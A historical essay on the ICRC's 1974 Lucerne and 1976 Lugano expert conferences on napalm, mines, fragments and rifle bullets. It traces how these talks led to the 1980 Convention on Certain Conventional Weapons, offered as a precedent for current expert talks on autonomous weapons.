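# The ICRC weapons conferences at Lucerne (1974) and Lugano (1976) as a precedent for expert talks on autonomous weapons

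## Why governments sent the weapons question to experts, 1868–1974

The Conference of Government Experts on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons met at Lucerne in the autumn of 1974 and at Lugano in early 1976 to examine napalm, high-velocity rifle bullets, mines, cluster bombs and other conventional arms. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva-based body that promotes and helps develop the law of armed conflict, convened both sessions. A UN conference took the subject further and in 1980 adopted the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which states have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, again through expert meetings. (An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action.)

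In a March paper, the ICRC (2026) itself argued from past practice that states have repeatedly restricted new weapons, citing mines as an example. In an August advocacy paper, it described more than a decade of expert talks under the CCW as the groundwork for regulation (ICRC, 2026). How far the 1970s support such an argument depends partly on why governments turned to experts, which was largely because of the state of the law at the time.

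### The two legal tests

The law of war has long had two general tests for weapons. A weapon must not cause unnecessary suffering, meaning injury to combatants beyond what a military purpose requires. It also must not have indiscriminate effects, meaning effects that strike civilians because the user cannot confine them to military targets.

The ICRC's *Weapons that may Cause Unnecessary Suffering or have Indiscriminate Effects* (1973) finds the unnecessary suffering test in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. The declaration's signatories reasoned that the only legitimate object of war is to weaken the enemy's forces, that disabling men is enough for this, and that weapons which uselessly aggravate the suffering of disabled men, or make their death inevitable, go too far. But they banned only projectiles under 400 grams that explode or carry inflammable substances. In 1899 states meeting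 at The Hague added a ban on dum-dum bullets, which expand or flatten easily in the body.

The Hague Regulations on land warfare, which states adopted in 1899 and revised in 1907, put the principle in general terms. The English translation forbids arms "calculated to cause unnecessary suffering", which suggests that the user's intention matters, while the authoritative French text covers any arms apt to cause superfluous injury, regardless of intent. This difference still mattered politically in the 1970s. George Aldrich, who led the US delegation to the treaty negotiations then under way in Geneva, circulated guidelines from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff with a State Department memorandum, *Response to Deputy Secretary of Defense on the Laws of War Conference* (Aldrich, 1975). The Joint Chiefs wanted the new treaty to forbid only the use of weapons "so as intentionally to cause unnecessary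 suffering".

The second test follows from the principle that armies fight the enemy's forces and spare civilians. The 1973 experts read the test as condemning weapons that by their nature cannot be directed with any certainty at a specific military target, and also weapons that armies typically use without that certainty. A few treaties had applied the idea to particular devices. Hague Convention VIII of 1907, for instance, requires an unanchored contact mine at sea to become harmless within an hour of its layer losing control of it.

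Neither test settles much when an army wants to keep the weapon. The experts admitted that "unnecessary" is hard to define, but they thought it covers at least a weapon that causes more suffering than the alternatives and offers no greater military advantage. Beyond that, somebody has to weigh military advantage against injury, and the two have no common unit. In 1918 the German government protested against American shotguns. The US Secretary of State replied that the Hague rule did not forbid them and that the army would not give them up. More than forty years later, the West German military manual still treated shotguns as illegal, while a US Army pamphlet treated them as lawful with suitable ammunition.

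Even close allies such as Britain and the United States disagreed about fire weapons. The British manual allowed flamethrowers and napalm against military targets but held their use against personnel unlawful in so far as it was calculated to cause unnecessary suffering. The US field manual permitted fire weapons "against targets requiring their use". It also stated that only the practice of states can show which weapons cause unnecessary suffering, namely their refraining from a weapon because they believe it has that effect. On that reading, the unnecessary-suffering test can confirm restraints that armies already observe but can hardly create new ones. The test of indiscriminate effects is similarly limited, because soldiers can use any weapon indiscriminately, so the fault lies more often in how a weapon is used than in the weapon itself.

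### The road to Lucerne

The ICRC had tried to be more specific in June 1955, when it published draft rules to protect civilians from indiscriminate warfare. The draft had a section on weapons, but governments did not turn it into a treaty. American forces used napalm in Korea and later in Vietnam. In the 1960s, a Red Cross conference at Vienna (1965) and a human rights conference at Teheran (1968) kept to principles. So did the UN General Assembly, which in December 1968 unanimously affirmed in resolution 2444 that parties to a conflict must distinguish civilians from fighters. In 1969 the ICRC told the next Red Cross conference, at Istanbul, that belligerents should also refrain from using weapons whose consequences escape their control "in space or time".

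The Istanbul meeting led to the drafting of two Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions of 1949, and the ICRC called in government experts to prepare them. The experts' conference, whose name is confusingly similar to that of the later one on weapons, first met in 1971, with experts from 39 governments. The 1972 session had more than 400 experts from 77 states, according to the ICRC's *Conference of Government Experts* (1972). At both sessions, Sweden and other countries asked for explicit bans on particular categories of conventional weapon, as *The Swiss draft Protocol on Small-Calibre Weapon Systems* (1995) recounts. The ICRC's drafts contained no such bans. According to Maresca's *Expert contributions to the Diplomatic Conference* (2009), the ICRC considered such discussions potentially sensitive and restated the general rules instead.

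Much of the 1972 debate was about where to discuss weapons. Several experts thought the question belonged to the Disarmament Conference, not the ICRC. Others wanted a meeting of the five major powers. One expert answered that a ban on using a weapon is not disarmament, and that the Disarmament Conference had few members while "virtually the whole world" was present in Geneva. But he conceded that nobody in the room was competent to judge how cruel or indiscriminate a given weapon was, so he backed the idea of a separate conference with legal, military and medical experts. Some of his colleagues dismissed the proposed bans as purely emotional and a waste of time.

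This led the experts of 19 governments to propose in writing that the ICRC consult specialists on conventional weapons that may cause unnecessary suffering or have indiscriminate effects. The proposal suited those who wanted bans, because the specialists could supply evidence, and probably also some who did not want them. In guidelines two years later, the Joint Chiefs opposed any substantive discussion of specific weapons at the treaty negotiations but allowed the US delegation to support procedural steps towards "an appropriate forum".

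The United Nations was working on napalm at the same time. In 1971 the General Assembly, in resolution 2852, asked the Secretary-General for a report on incendiary weapons, which are designed mainly to burn people or set fire to objects. The report appeared in October 1972, and the ICRC reprinted an abstract of it the following year. Napalm is petrol or a similar fuel with a thickener that makes it stick. A typical aircraft bomb held about 400 litres and splashed them over an ellipse some 120 metres long and 25 wide. A victim with burns over more than 60 per cent of the body usually died unless treated in a modern burn hospital. Incendiary raids on Tokyo in March 1945 had killed an estimated 83,800 people. According to the abstract, newer fragmentation and shaped-charge weapons were already displacing incendiaries in the best-equipped forces. This was of some importance for later bargaining,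 because it meant that advanced armies were beginning to have less need of the weapon with the worst public reputation.

The General Assembly then requested a survey of existing rules on specific weapons (resolution 3032, 1972) and passed another resolution on napalm by a large majority (resolution 3076, 1973).

### The 1973 expert report

In response to the 19 governments, the ICRC convened a working group that met in Geneva for two short sessions, in February–March and June 1973. It invited experts from the countries behind the proposal, and a few others joined. The published list has 36 people from 20 countries, most of them officers, ministry lawyers, diplomats or doctors in state service, along with representatives of the United Nations, the World Health Organization, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and a committee of non-governmental organisations. The Soviet member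 came from the foreign ministry in Moscow. The only American was a retired air force colonel from the Center for Defense Information, a private body in Washington. Individual experts drafted the report's chapters, the ICRC edited them, and the group revised the edited text in June.

The experts sorted weapons by how they injure: explosive, penetrating, incendiary, nuclear, biological and chemical. They largely set aside the last three because the UN and the World Health Organization had already reported on them, and devoted four chapters to the rest.

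The chapter on small-calibre projectiles (light rifle bullets) deals mainly with the effects of speed. The 5.56 mm bullet of the American M-16 rifle left the muzzle at about 980 metres per second with less than half the energy of the older 7.62 mm round. It could still wound more severely, because a fast, light bullet tends to tumble or break up in the body and so transfers more of its energy. An ordinary jacketed bullet travelling below about 800 metres per second typically transferred a fifth of its energy. The experts wrote that wounds above that speed are of a different kind and may resemble those caused by the banned dum-dum bullet.

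The experts were concerned about how large an area fragmentation weapons could cover. One much-used cluster bomb held nearly 700 bomblets with some 300 pellets each, about 200,000 pellets in all, and could cover a strip 300 metres by 900. The experts classed mines and booby-traps as "time-delay weapons", which can endanger civilians for days or years. About 30 grams of explosive is enough to destroy a soldier's foot, so a larger charge worsens the injury without adding much military effect. The experts noted that a device to disarm a mine after a set period could reduce the danger to civilians, but that the self-destruct mechanisms in air-dropped explosives often failed. The chapter on incendiaries is the abstract of the UN report.

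Because the law forbids unnecessary suffering, the experts looked for a way to measure how much suffering a weapon causes. They tried pain, probability of death and lasting disability, and concluded that none gave more than "the crudest guidance". Pain depends on the victim's mind as well as the wound, and men had walked on broken legs in the excitement of battle without feeling pain. Disability varies too much from case to case, and more than half of battle casualties usually returned to duty within a few weeks.

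Death rates depend on medical care as well as on weapons, so they are an unreliable measure of a weapon's effects, even though deaths look easier to count. The death rate among American battle casualties fell from 17 per cent in the First World War to around 2 per cent in Korea and Vietnam because surgery and transport had improved, even as weapons grew more destructive. The same bullet is therefore far more likely to kill a villager than a soldier with access to a helicopter and a field hospital. Even the firmest-looking figure had little data behind it. The experts called death "statistically inevitable" for a patient with more than five injured abdominal organs, but the American wartime table they printed in support includes only three such patients.

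The experts described their report as "purely documentary" and did not propose banning or limiting any weapon, although they and the ICRC hoped that this might one day be possible. The closing remarks go somewhat further than documentation. In them, the experts wrote that high-velocity bullets typically cause injuries well beyond what is needed to put a soldier out of action, and called for governments to review these bullets and certain fragmentation weapons, as well as incendiaries, with a view to possible restrictions "or even prohibition".

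A chapter on future weapons spends two paragraphs on automated targeting. As soldiers became more vulnerable, the experts expected armies to rely more on unmanned systems, including remotely piloted drones and ground sensors "linked electronically to automated fire-control devices" that could direct weapons at whatever the sensors indicated. They expected smaller and cheaper computers to speed this up. But they warned that an enemy can jam or deceive electronic controls, so replacing human control over targeting with such controls might make attacks less discriminate and cancel some of the precision that homing devices offered. People now make a similar argument about autonomous weapons. However, the experts themselves called the chapter speculative, used the laser as its worked example, and did not include sensors among the weapons for which they urged government review.

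### Who met where, and who the experts were

In the same report the ICRC offered to convene a conference of government experts if the need were felt. By 1974 two separate bodies had weapons on their agendas. The Swiss government convened the Diplomatic Conference in Geneva, where states negotiated the two Additional Protocols in four sessions between February 1974 and June 1977. It set up an Ad Hoc Committee on Conventional Weapons, made up of state delegations. The Conference of Government Experts, at Lucerne and Lugano, was the ICRC's own meeting and could not adopt resolutions. The Lucerne report linked the two bodies. *Conference of Government Experts* records that the ICRC sent it to governments and to the UN Secretary-General, and that the Ad Hoc Committee consulted it at its 1975 session.

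The Ad Hoc Committee began cautiously. According to the Federal Political Department's *Official Records of the Diplomatic Conference* (1978), its chairman envisaged discussing weapons in March 1974 without making any decisions of substance. Delegates reworded their agenda to refer to weapons that "may be deemed to cause" unnecessary suffering, to avoid prejudging the matter. A similar phrase survives in the full title of the 1980 treaty.

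A government expert, in all these meetings, is a specialist whom a government chooses and sends. Under the rules of the 1972 conference, the experts expressed personal views and any vote only indicated opinion, so they could explore a position without committing their governments. They were still not independent of those governments. Hans Blix of the Swedish foreign ministry, Dieter Fleck of the West German defence ministry and the Mexican diplomat Miguel Marín-Bosch all sat in the 1973 working group, then spoke for their governments in the Ad Hoc Committee nine months later. Fleck, by then a delegate, warned that governments would want to reflect carefully on how new bans might affect "the balance of deterrence". At its March 2014 meeting on autonomous weapons, the ICRC still counted government experts from 21 states separately from 13 individual experts.

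Blix gave the Ad Hoc Committee the clearest account of what experts could do. He argued that a ban on using a weapon needs no inspectors. Anybody can mix napalm from petrol and aluminium soap, so a ban on making it would be hopeless, but its use in war would come to light at once. He therefore thought joint study of the suffering a weapon causes was worthwhile, though the decision to prohibit it was political. He also pointed out that an authoritative finding that a weapon causes unnecessary suffering would amount to a ban, without further agreement. A government that wanted to keep a weapon thus had good reason to make sure its experts never reached such a finding.

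## What the experts did at Lucerne and Lugano, 1974–1976

### From surveying weapons to debating bans

The ICRC could not pay for the Conference of Government Experts out of its regular budget. According to the Federal Political Department's records, the ICRC put the cost at about 500,000 Swiss francs and told delegates in March 1974 that the meeting depended on voluntary pledges. The first session opened at Lucerne on 24 September 1974, three months later than the ICRC had proposed, and closed on 18 October. The ICRC reported in *Conference of Government Experts on Weapons* (1974) that about 150 experts from some fifty countries attended. National liberation movements, the United Nations and the World Health Organization also sent representatives.

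Jean Pictet, the ICRC's vice-president, presided over both sessions. Frits Kalshoven of the Netherlands was the rapporteur, the official who summarises the discussion. He was also rapporteur of the Diplomatic Conference's Ad Hoc Committee, and reported to it orally on the first session in February 1975 and on the second in May 1976.

At Lucerne, the experts mainly surveyed the facts. They met in plenary throughout, except for an informal group on how to define incendiary munitions. They began with the legal tests but agreed on no wording. Some held that the only military purpose to weigh against suffering is putting an enemy soldier out of action. Others also counted destroying equipment and protecting one's own troops, which makes it easier to call an injury necessary. Some experts denied that any conventional weapon is indiscriminate by nature. Kalshoven said the debate had disappointed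 a few experts who wanted criteria they could apply "almost automatically" to any weapon.

Most participants wanted a second session that would concentrate on weapons that had been, or were likely to be, proposed for a ban or restriction. The ICRC agreed, but its president, Eric Martin, said at the opening that it expected "tangible results", even if only on a few subjects, according to the ICRC's *International Review of the Red Cross* (1976). The session met at Lugano from 28 January to 26 February 1976, again with about 150 experts, now from 43 states. Erich Kussbach of Austria chaired a general working group, which set up subgroups on mines and booby traps, on small-calibre projectiles, and on general and legal questions.

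The ICRC had drafted a new rule for Lugano on what the experts could decide. As in 1972, they spoke only for themselves. The conference could put proposals or wishes to governments but could not pass resolutions. It reached conclusions by consensus, and where consensus failed, the report recorded the differing opinions, so a majority could not outvote a minority. This mattered because 21 states, among them Sweden, Mexico, Egypt, Switzerland and Yugoslavia, were sponsoring broad bans on several kinds of weapon, while some militarily advanced states considered the bans unjustified or in need of more study.

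The experts' independence was fairly nominal by then. The Swiss government gave the session a status similar to a diplomatic conference's, which allowed experts to exchange coded messages with their capitals. Kalshoven observed that the proportion of diplomats had risen markedly, because proposals for bans involved governments far more directly than a general survey had. The general working group met without minute-takers to encourage people to speak more freely, but according to Kalshoven they read out speeches as long as those they gave in plenary.

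### Incendiary weapons

At Lucerne the informal group agreed on a definition of incendiary munitions, but not on whether it covered certain armour-piercing and anti-aircraft rounds that also cause fires. All the experts condemned the massive use of fire against civilian population centres. They otherwise drew opposite conclusions, partly because they had brought conflicting data, some of which contradicted the UN's 1972 report on napalm. Experts who opposed a ban accepted that a burn is probably the worst kind of wound, but they doubted that incendiaries cause exceptionally many casualties and feared that their replacements might injure more people.

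The experts at Lugano had specific texts to discuss. *Armas incendiarias y otras armas convencionales determinadas* (1976), a report by the United Nations Secretary-General, is the main account of them. The 21 states proposed to ban all incendiary weapons, except munitions whose incendiary effect is only incidental and those that combine fire with penetration or fragmentation and are used against aircraft, armoured vehicles and similar targets. They argued that more humane weapons could easily replace incendiaries, and that a complete ban is easier to apply than a partial one. Mexico wanted a stricter ban, without the exception for anti-aircraft and anti-armour munitions. The opponents answered that nobody had proved that incendiaries cause more suffering than other weapons. Some experts from less advanced countries wanted to ban only the larger incendiaries and keep simple ones that one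 man can handle, so the dispute was not simply between strong armies and weak ones.

Eleven states, including the United States, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan, proposed a much narrower text. It prohibited incendiary attacks on cities, villages and other concentrations of civilians, but allowed attacks on specific military objectives inside them if the attacks were otherwise lawful and the attacker took all feasible precautions. It gave soldiers no protection. Kalshoven, apparently referring to this text, described one extreme at Lugano as wanting only to reaffirm rules for civilians that a committee of the Diplomatic Conference had already adopted.

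The Dutch sought a middle position. Their rules for populated areas resembled those of the eleven but were stricter on flame munitions such as napalm. Aircraft could use these against a military target in a town only if ground forces were fighting there or about to. A second part of the text restricted napalm on the battlefield. Its exceptions included close support of troops, fortified positions, military airfields, armoured targets, interdiction and landings from the sea, which were probably most of the uses air forces wanted napalm for. The Dutch reasoned that in these situations pilots could use napalm very accurately and the alternatives would often cause more suffering.

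The supporters of a total ban objected that such limited rules neglected combatants and that the term "military objective" was vague and open to abuse. They also feared that forbidding fire against non-military targets might imply that other weapons were allowed. Some opponents thought even the limited rules went too far, especially on napalm. Sweden suggested that a full ban might be more acceptable if it took effect only after a fixed period, such as five years, so that armies could prepare substitutes. Kalshoven reported considerable sympathy for the Dutch rules on civilians but no real negotiation between the two sides. He thought the will to negotiate was largely lacking.

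### Mines and booby traps

The talks on mines went better, partly because the main proposal came from countries with modern armies and did not ask anyone to give mines up. France, the Netherlands and Britain proposed four rules:

- Armies would record the location of every minefield with more than 20 mines and publish it after hostilities ended.
- They would not scatter mines from a distance, for instance from aircraft, unless each mine had a neutralising mechanism or they marked the area.
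- In populated areas away from ground combat, they would place mines and booby traps by hand only on or near military objectives, or with due precautions for civilians.
- They would not use booby traps that kill or injure by non-explosive means, or attach traps to protective emblems, the wounded or dead, graves, medical equipment or toys.

The 21 states had proposed only one rule on mines, a ban on laying anti-personnel land mines from aircraft. The military experts in the subgroup therefore worked from the three-country text. The first objection to it was that soldiers might not always be able to record minefields. One of the sponsors then suggested amending it to require armies to record all defensive minefields planned in advance, and others where possible. The amendment found wide support, although it exempted hastily laid minefields, which are the hardest to find later.

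The Philippines wanted to remove non-explosive traps from the list of forbidden booby traps, while Switzerland and Israel wanted to add traps in objects in everyday civilian use. Mexico and Switzerland also proposed banning bombs and shells with fuses that delay the explosion for 24 hours or more after impact, to protect rescue workers as well as residents. According to Kalshoven, most experts saw little practical value in the idea, but Mexico's delegate later disputed that it had lacked support.

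Accounts differ slightly on how far the subgroup got. The United Nations report describes a broad consensus that the rule on scattered mines was satisfactory and an advance on existing law. Kalshoven said the group had not agreed on it, though even the sponsors of the stricter ban accepted that the three-country text was a step forward. Either way, the experts had a detailed draft that both camps were willing to work on, which they did not have for incendiaries.

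### Fragments and blast

Mexico and Switzerland had more success with a proposal on weapons whose fragments doctors cannot find in the body. Some plastics are about as dense as human tissue, so they barely show on an X-ray. Steel fragments can also escape detection if they are smaller than about 0.6 mm. The original text referred to fragments that the usual medical methods cannot detect. After criticism and an amendment from Australia, the sponsors narrowed it to weapons "the primary effect of which is to injure" by fragments that X-rays cannot detect.

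This was the least controversial proposal of the session, and almost nobody opposed the principle. Some experts still disliked the reference to X-rays and wanted to include other ordinary medical methods. The experts worked by consensus, without votes. According to the Mexican delegate, they were about to adopt the text when one of them raised a linguistic question, and that was enough to prevent a consensus.

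Cluster weapons and flechettes (small darts that a shell releases in large numbers) were far more contentious. The 21 states wanted to ban both because these weapons cause multiple wounds and spread over wide areas. One delegation replied with a study in which newer munitions, which break into fragments of controlled size, caused more multiple injuries but fewer deaths than older shells. Sweden suggested limiting the area that one munition could cover, perhaps to one square kilometre. Critics answered that an army could fire more munitions, and that the danger to civilians depends on where it fires them.

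Fuel-air explosives spread a cloud of fuel and detonate it, killing mainly by blast. Sweden proposed banning the use against people of weapons that rely only on shock waves in the air. Other experts pointed out that this would also cover some hand grenades and land mines. A Swiss alternative covered any military detonation of gas-air or dust-air mixtures, including to clear minefields, the main use that the weapon's defenders cited. Many experts said they had too little information to judge. Others thought it hardly right to wait for evidence from future battlefields.

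### Rifle bullets

The argument over small-calibre projectiles was the most technical, and much of it concerned tumbling. A bullet that turns sideways in flesh pushes against far more tissue and briefly opens a cavity much wider than its track. *The Swiss draft Protocol on Small-Calibre Weapon Systems* explains that this stretching can tear muscle, rupture blood vessels and break bones the bullet never touched.

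In 1973 the ICRC's experts had attributed the severe wounds from new rifles largely to the speed of the bullets. At Lucerne the experts compared computer models, test shots into gelatine and anaesthetised animals, and records of human casualties. They generally agreed that earlier publications had overstated the importance of speed, and that the bullet's shape, spin and angle of impact were also likely to matter. They all recognised the high military value of these rifles, but most felt unable to say whether the wounds amounted to unnecessary suffering, and called for more research.

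The 21 states' text would have banned small-calibre projectiles that deform or tumble in the body, create an intense hydrodynamic shock there or produce secondary projectiles there. It treated all four effects as results of the bullet's shape or velocity, which the critics at Lugano called an unproven assumption. The sponsors offered to modify the text but still opposed bullets that tumble or deform.

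Governments had done some of the research in the meantime. Several experts had attended an international symposium on gunshot wounds in Gothenburg, Sweden, in July 1975. They described its experiments, and one reported on follow-up studies. Indonesia submitted the results of firing various bullets into blocks of soap from different distances, and Japan described how bullets behave in water. Soap and gelatine are useful test materials because they are cheap, uniform and about as dense as soft tissue. But laboratories used different materials and methods, so their results were hard to compare. Some experts suggested that specialists devise a standard test that simulated human tissue as closely as possible.

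A subgroup of technical experts took up the question. Kalshoven described its first meeting as a gathering of ambassadors "with some technical specialists hovering in the background". The ambassadors discussed which topics the specialists would be allowed to discuss. Once the specialists began work, two of them, from countries active in such testing, argued that even a simple standard would take a great deal of complex work and bring little benefit, especially as the tests might directly involve national security, but they were willing to consider exchanging information. In its final statement, the subgroup said the problem was too complex for it to reach any conclusion in the time available, and encouraged further national research and international cooperation.

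The science does appear to have been unsettled. The experts had just revised their view of velocity, and later research complicated it again. According to *The Swiss draft Protocol on Small-Calibre Weapon Systems*, an ordinary jacketed bullet that strikes at less than about 600 metres per second stays intact even when it tumbles, while at higher speeds the stress of tumbling deforms it. Chance also plays a part, because a bullet wobbles slightly for the first 10 to 20 metres of flight, so two identical bullets fired at close range can start to tumble at quite different depths in the body. A ban on all tumbling would also have been too crude, because in later test firings even the older 7.62 mm NATO bullet began to release its energy rapidly after about 19 centimetres. A workable rule had to specify how early a bullet may tumble, so governments needed an agreed test.

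Some participants nevertheless saw the calls for research as a way to delay. One expert at Lugano argued that technical considerations and requests for more study were obscuring the simple fact that certain bullets wound more severely than others and so cause superfluous injury. He thought enough was known to ban them in principle. A Mexican delegate had already complained in March 1974 that the powers with the greatest technical knowledge were raising complications that might postpone agreement indefinitely. After Lugano, Hans Blix of Sweden told the Ad Hoc Committee that the data were as good as anyone could reasonably expect, except perhaps for what governments were withholding.

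The suspicion had some basis. A US Army laboratory had already compared the wounding power of M-16 ammunition in 1969, mainly by how much energy the bullets transferred. The laboratory was measuring how well bullets incapacitate, not whether they cause unnecessary suffering, but a government that could make such comparisons could presumably have helped design a common test. Kalshoven, who accepted that the experiments should continue, attributed the subgroup's failure only "partly" to the difficulty of the subject. The uncertainty was probably genuine, but some of the states best able to reduce it had little wish to do so through a shared standard.

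### Weapons that did not exist yet

At Lucerne the discussion of future weapons covered lasers, microwave and infrasound devices, light flashes, environmental warfare and new forms of electronic warfare. Kalshoven's account does not mention the automated fire control that the 1973 experts had speculated about. The Lucerne experts called for national and international procedures to review new weapons in good time.

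The experts at Lugano spent relatively little time on the subject. Some doubted that states could ban newly developed weapons on humanitarian grounds. They suggested instead a clear reaffirmation that humanitarian principles apply to weapon design, which might deter designers. Most who spoke about monitoring preferred national reviews, in which a government checks its own new weapons against the law. Several states had already introduced such reviews, and Canada announced that it would set up a body to conduct them. One suggestion was an agreement requiring every state to introduce them.

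Not everybody trusted governments to check themselves. Kalshoven saw a use for an international watchdog, though he did not expect states to let inspectors watch their weapon designers at work. Mexico proposed making the Conference of Government Experts permanent so that it could continue its studies. Kalshoven thought the proposal reflected pessimism about getting a proper international review body soon. He welcomed the idea, but joked that under the rules he would then remain rapporteur, and suggested that somebody else might take on the working group.

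The subgroup on general and legal questions also had to discuss something that did not exist, since it had no draft treaty. It debated whether a state could ignore a ban once its enemy had broken it, or could resort only to limited reprisals. Some experts rejected reprisals as inhumane. Several said they were merely thinking aloud, and the subgroup made no recommendations.

### Two verdicts on Lugano

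Kussbach closed the general working group with his personal impressions, which the United Nations report summarises. He said consensus on incendiaries had proved harder than expected, but there had been serious efforts to narrow the differences for the first time. He found the talks on mines encouraging, particularly on recording minefields, and considered the text on undetectable fragments an excellent basis for a future ban. On bullets, he could report only a wish for more research and cooperation. Overall, he judged the progress limited but encouraging, and saw more flexibility than before. In his closing words, printed in the ICRC's *Conference of Government Experts on Weapons* (1976), Pictet spoke of considerable progress since Lucerne but added that the last word had not yet been said.

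The Federal Political Department's records show that Kalshoven was less hopeful when he reported to the Ad Hoc Committee that May. He said the working groups had looked for areas of agreement but more often than not had identified areas of disagreement. Canada's delegate answered that there were at least four areas of potential agreement, and Mexico's complained that the rapporteur had mentioned only the divergent opinions. But Kalshoven's summary fits most of the weapons on the agenda.

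## From the experts' reports to the 1980 convention, 1976–1980

### The last two sessions in Geneva

After Lugano the weapons question went back to the Diplomatic Conference, where the Ad Hoc Committee had two sessions left. It made little use of the experts' work in 1976. Some delegations thought disarmament bodies should decide such matters, not a conference on humanitarian law. Others asked for a working group to go through the proposals, but the committee did not set one up. The Federal Political Department's records show that delegates were still divided over whether the experts had gathered enough data to agree on any rules.

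The ICRC's representative said his organisation had proposed no rules itself because any proposal it made would have had to be a general prohibition of most of the weapons under discussion, and it was for governments to take account of national defence.

In 1977 the committee created a working group, which met nine times between 26 April and 19 May. Its task was to define areas of agreement and disagreement, and some delegations stressed that it had no mandate to negotiate texts. It spent most of its time on the three subjects on which talks had advanced furthest. It agreed unanimously on undetectable fragments. On mines, the sponsors of two rival drafts met informally four times and produced a common text, with the disputed words in square brackets. On incendiaries, the group had six main proposals, and its British chairman, John Taylor, reported no success in reconciling them.

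On the other weapons, delegations mostly argued about each other's experiments. Sweden wanted to ban the use of fuel-air explosives against people because almost everybody inside the burning cloud would die, even soldiers in foxholes. Another delegation, citing tests on monkeys and sheep, replied that an ordinary high-explosive shell was just as lethal near the point of burst and that fuel-air weapons caused milder wounds further out. It also said that the rabbits in the Swedish tests were a poor model for humans. The Swedes answered that rabbits were well established in research on blast injuries.

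The argument about bullets was much the same. In coordinated Austrian, Swedish and Swiss tests, 5.56 mm bullets deformed and broke up in about 100 per cent of cases when they passed through at least 130 mm of tissue, while 7.62 mm bullets did not. A critic objected that soap blocks and living tissue gave very different results, so the tests could not predict wounds in people. Sweden found it puzzling that states were willing to use such materials to check that a bullet wounds severely enough, but rejected them as evidence that it wounds too severely.

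The delegates also disagreed about how to make decisions. Canada, Denmark, West Germany and Britain wanted any further work to proceed by general agreement. Another committee of the conference had just approved an article, backed by other states, that would create a permanent body to review weapons. One defender of the article said that consensus was producing no results and that a "democratic approach" was necessary. The article failed in the plenary. The Additional Protocols of June 1977 therefore restate the general tests for weapons but ban none of the weapons the experts had studied.

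### The move to the United Nations

The General Assembly took over the subject in resolution 32/152 of 19 December 1977. It called a UN conference for 1979, with a preparatory conference first, and asked governments to build on the common ground they had found. It also asked them to seek "the broadest possible agreement" in each case, which favoured consensus without requiring it.

The preparatory conference met in August and September 1978, with 74 states, and again in March and April 1979, with 68. The United Nations' *Report of the Preparatory Conference* (1979) records that some delegations wanted the General Assembly's rules of procedure, which provide for majority votes, while others wanted consensus on all matters of substance. The delegations never settled this, and the draft rules they sent to the main conference left out the chapter on decision-making. The preparatory conference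 took all its own decisions without voting, so the experts' way of working continued, largely by habit.

Mexico proposed the structure of the treaty, a general agreement with optional protocols on particular weapons. This structure made the treaty easier to join, because a government could accept some rules and decline others. The final version requires a state to accept at least two protocols.

The main conference met in Geneva in September 1979 and again in September and October 1980. According to the drafting committee's report to the United Nations (1980), the committee received the complete draft of the convention only after a decision of 9 October. It approved the final texts on 10 October, and the conference adopted them by consensus the same day.

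| Weapon | Position in April 1979 | Result by October 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Undetectable fragments | Agreed text | Ban (Protocol I) |
| Mines and booby traps | Mostly agreed, some wording in brackets | Restrictions (Protocol II) |
| Incendiary weapons | Competing rules side by side | Restrictions to protect civilians (Protocol III) |
| Small-calibre bullets | Technical disagreement | Resolution only |
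| Cluster weapons and flechettes | Left for further study | No rule |
| Fuel-air explosives | Left for further study | No rule |

### What the protocols permit

Protocol I, a single sentence, bans any weapon whose primary effect is to injure by fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the body. By 1979, forty states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, had sponsored this exact wording. It differs little from the text that nearly passed at Lugano. The sponsors had reassured doubters that it would not affect mines or shells with plastic casings that injure mainly by blast.

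Protocol II regulates the use of mines and booby traps but does not ban them outright. *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (2005) reprints the text. The protocol's rules on recording minefields and on placing mines in populated areas stayed close to the amended three-country text from Lugano. It added traps attached to food, kitchen utensils, religious objects and animals to the Lugano list of forbidden booby traps.

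The rule on mines scattered from a distance became weaker during the negotiations. The 1979 draft required every such mine to have a mechanism that would neutralise or destroy it once it had served its purpose. The final text lets an army omit the mechanism if it can record the mines' location accurately. In 1979 several delegations also wanted to oblige whoever laid mines to help remove them after a war, including mines already in the ground. Others said their countries could never accept this, and the protocol only calls on the parties to try to agree on clearance.

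Incendiaries were much further from agreement. A drafting group under an East German officer, Rolf Felber, met three times in 1979 and produced a text of mostly bracketed alternatives, the first of which was a total ban. Another would have forbidden incendiary attacks on soldiers unless they were in or near armoured vehicles, field fortifications or similar objectives, or the situation required close air support.

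None of the proposed protections for soldiers made it into Protocol III, so an air force can still lawfully drop napalm on troops in open country, subject to the general rule on unnecessary suffering. The protocol forbids incendiary attacks on civilians. It also forbids dropping incendiary weapons from aircraft on a military objective within a concentration of civilians. Ground forces may attack such an objective with flamethrowers or incendiary shells if the objective is clearly separated from the civilians and the attackers take all feasible precautions. Forests are protected unless they conceal combatants or military objectives. The definition of incendiary weapons excludes munitions that burn only incidentally, such as flares and smoke shells, and many that combine fire with blast or fragments.

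The rule on aircraft was still a real change, because both the eleven-state text and the Dutch compromise at Lugano would have allowed some napalm attacks from the air on military targets in towns.

### Bullets, cluster bombs and fuel-air explosives

By 1978 the supporters of a rule on bullets had accepted the experts' doubts about velocity. Mexico, Sweden and Zaire now based their case on how soon a bullet tumbles and releases its energy, and conceded that some small-calibre bullets stay quite stable in the body. They concluded from this that armies could have lighter rifles without more severe wounds if manufacturers chose the right bullet design and spin.

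Sweden and Mexico then drafted a limit on energy transfer, and Sweden suggested the ordinary 7.62 mm NATO round as a possible benchmark. An informal working group discussed the draft at three meetings in 1979 without trying to agree on a text. One dispute was over the depth at which to measure energy transfer. Sweden proposed 70 and 140 mm, calling the second roughly the average thickness of the body. Others thought wounds to the trunk averaged 250 to 300 mm. The choice mattered because older bullets also tumble eventually, so a longer measuring distance would make the new ones look less exceptional.

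The main conference did not agree on a protocol. On 28 September 1979 it adopted the United Nations' *Resolution on Small-Calibre Weapon Systems* (1979), which it later annexed to its Final Act. The non-binding resolution invited governments to continue research into wounding effects, with the aim of developing a standard method of assessment, and appealed to them to take the utmost care in developing such weapons to avoid an unnecessary increase in injuries.

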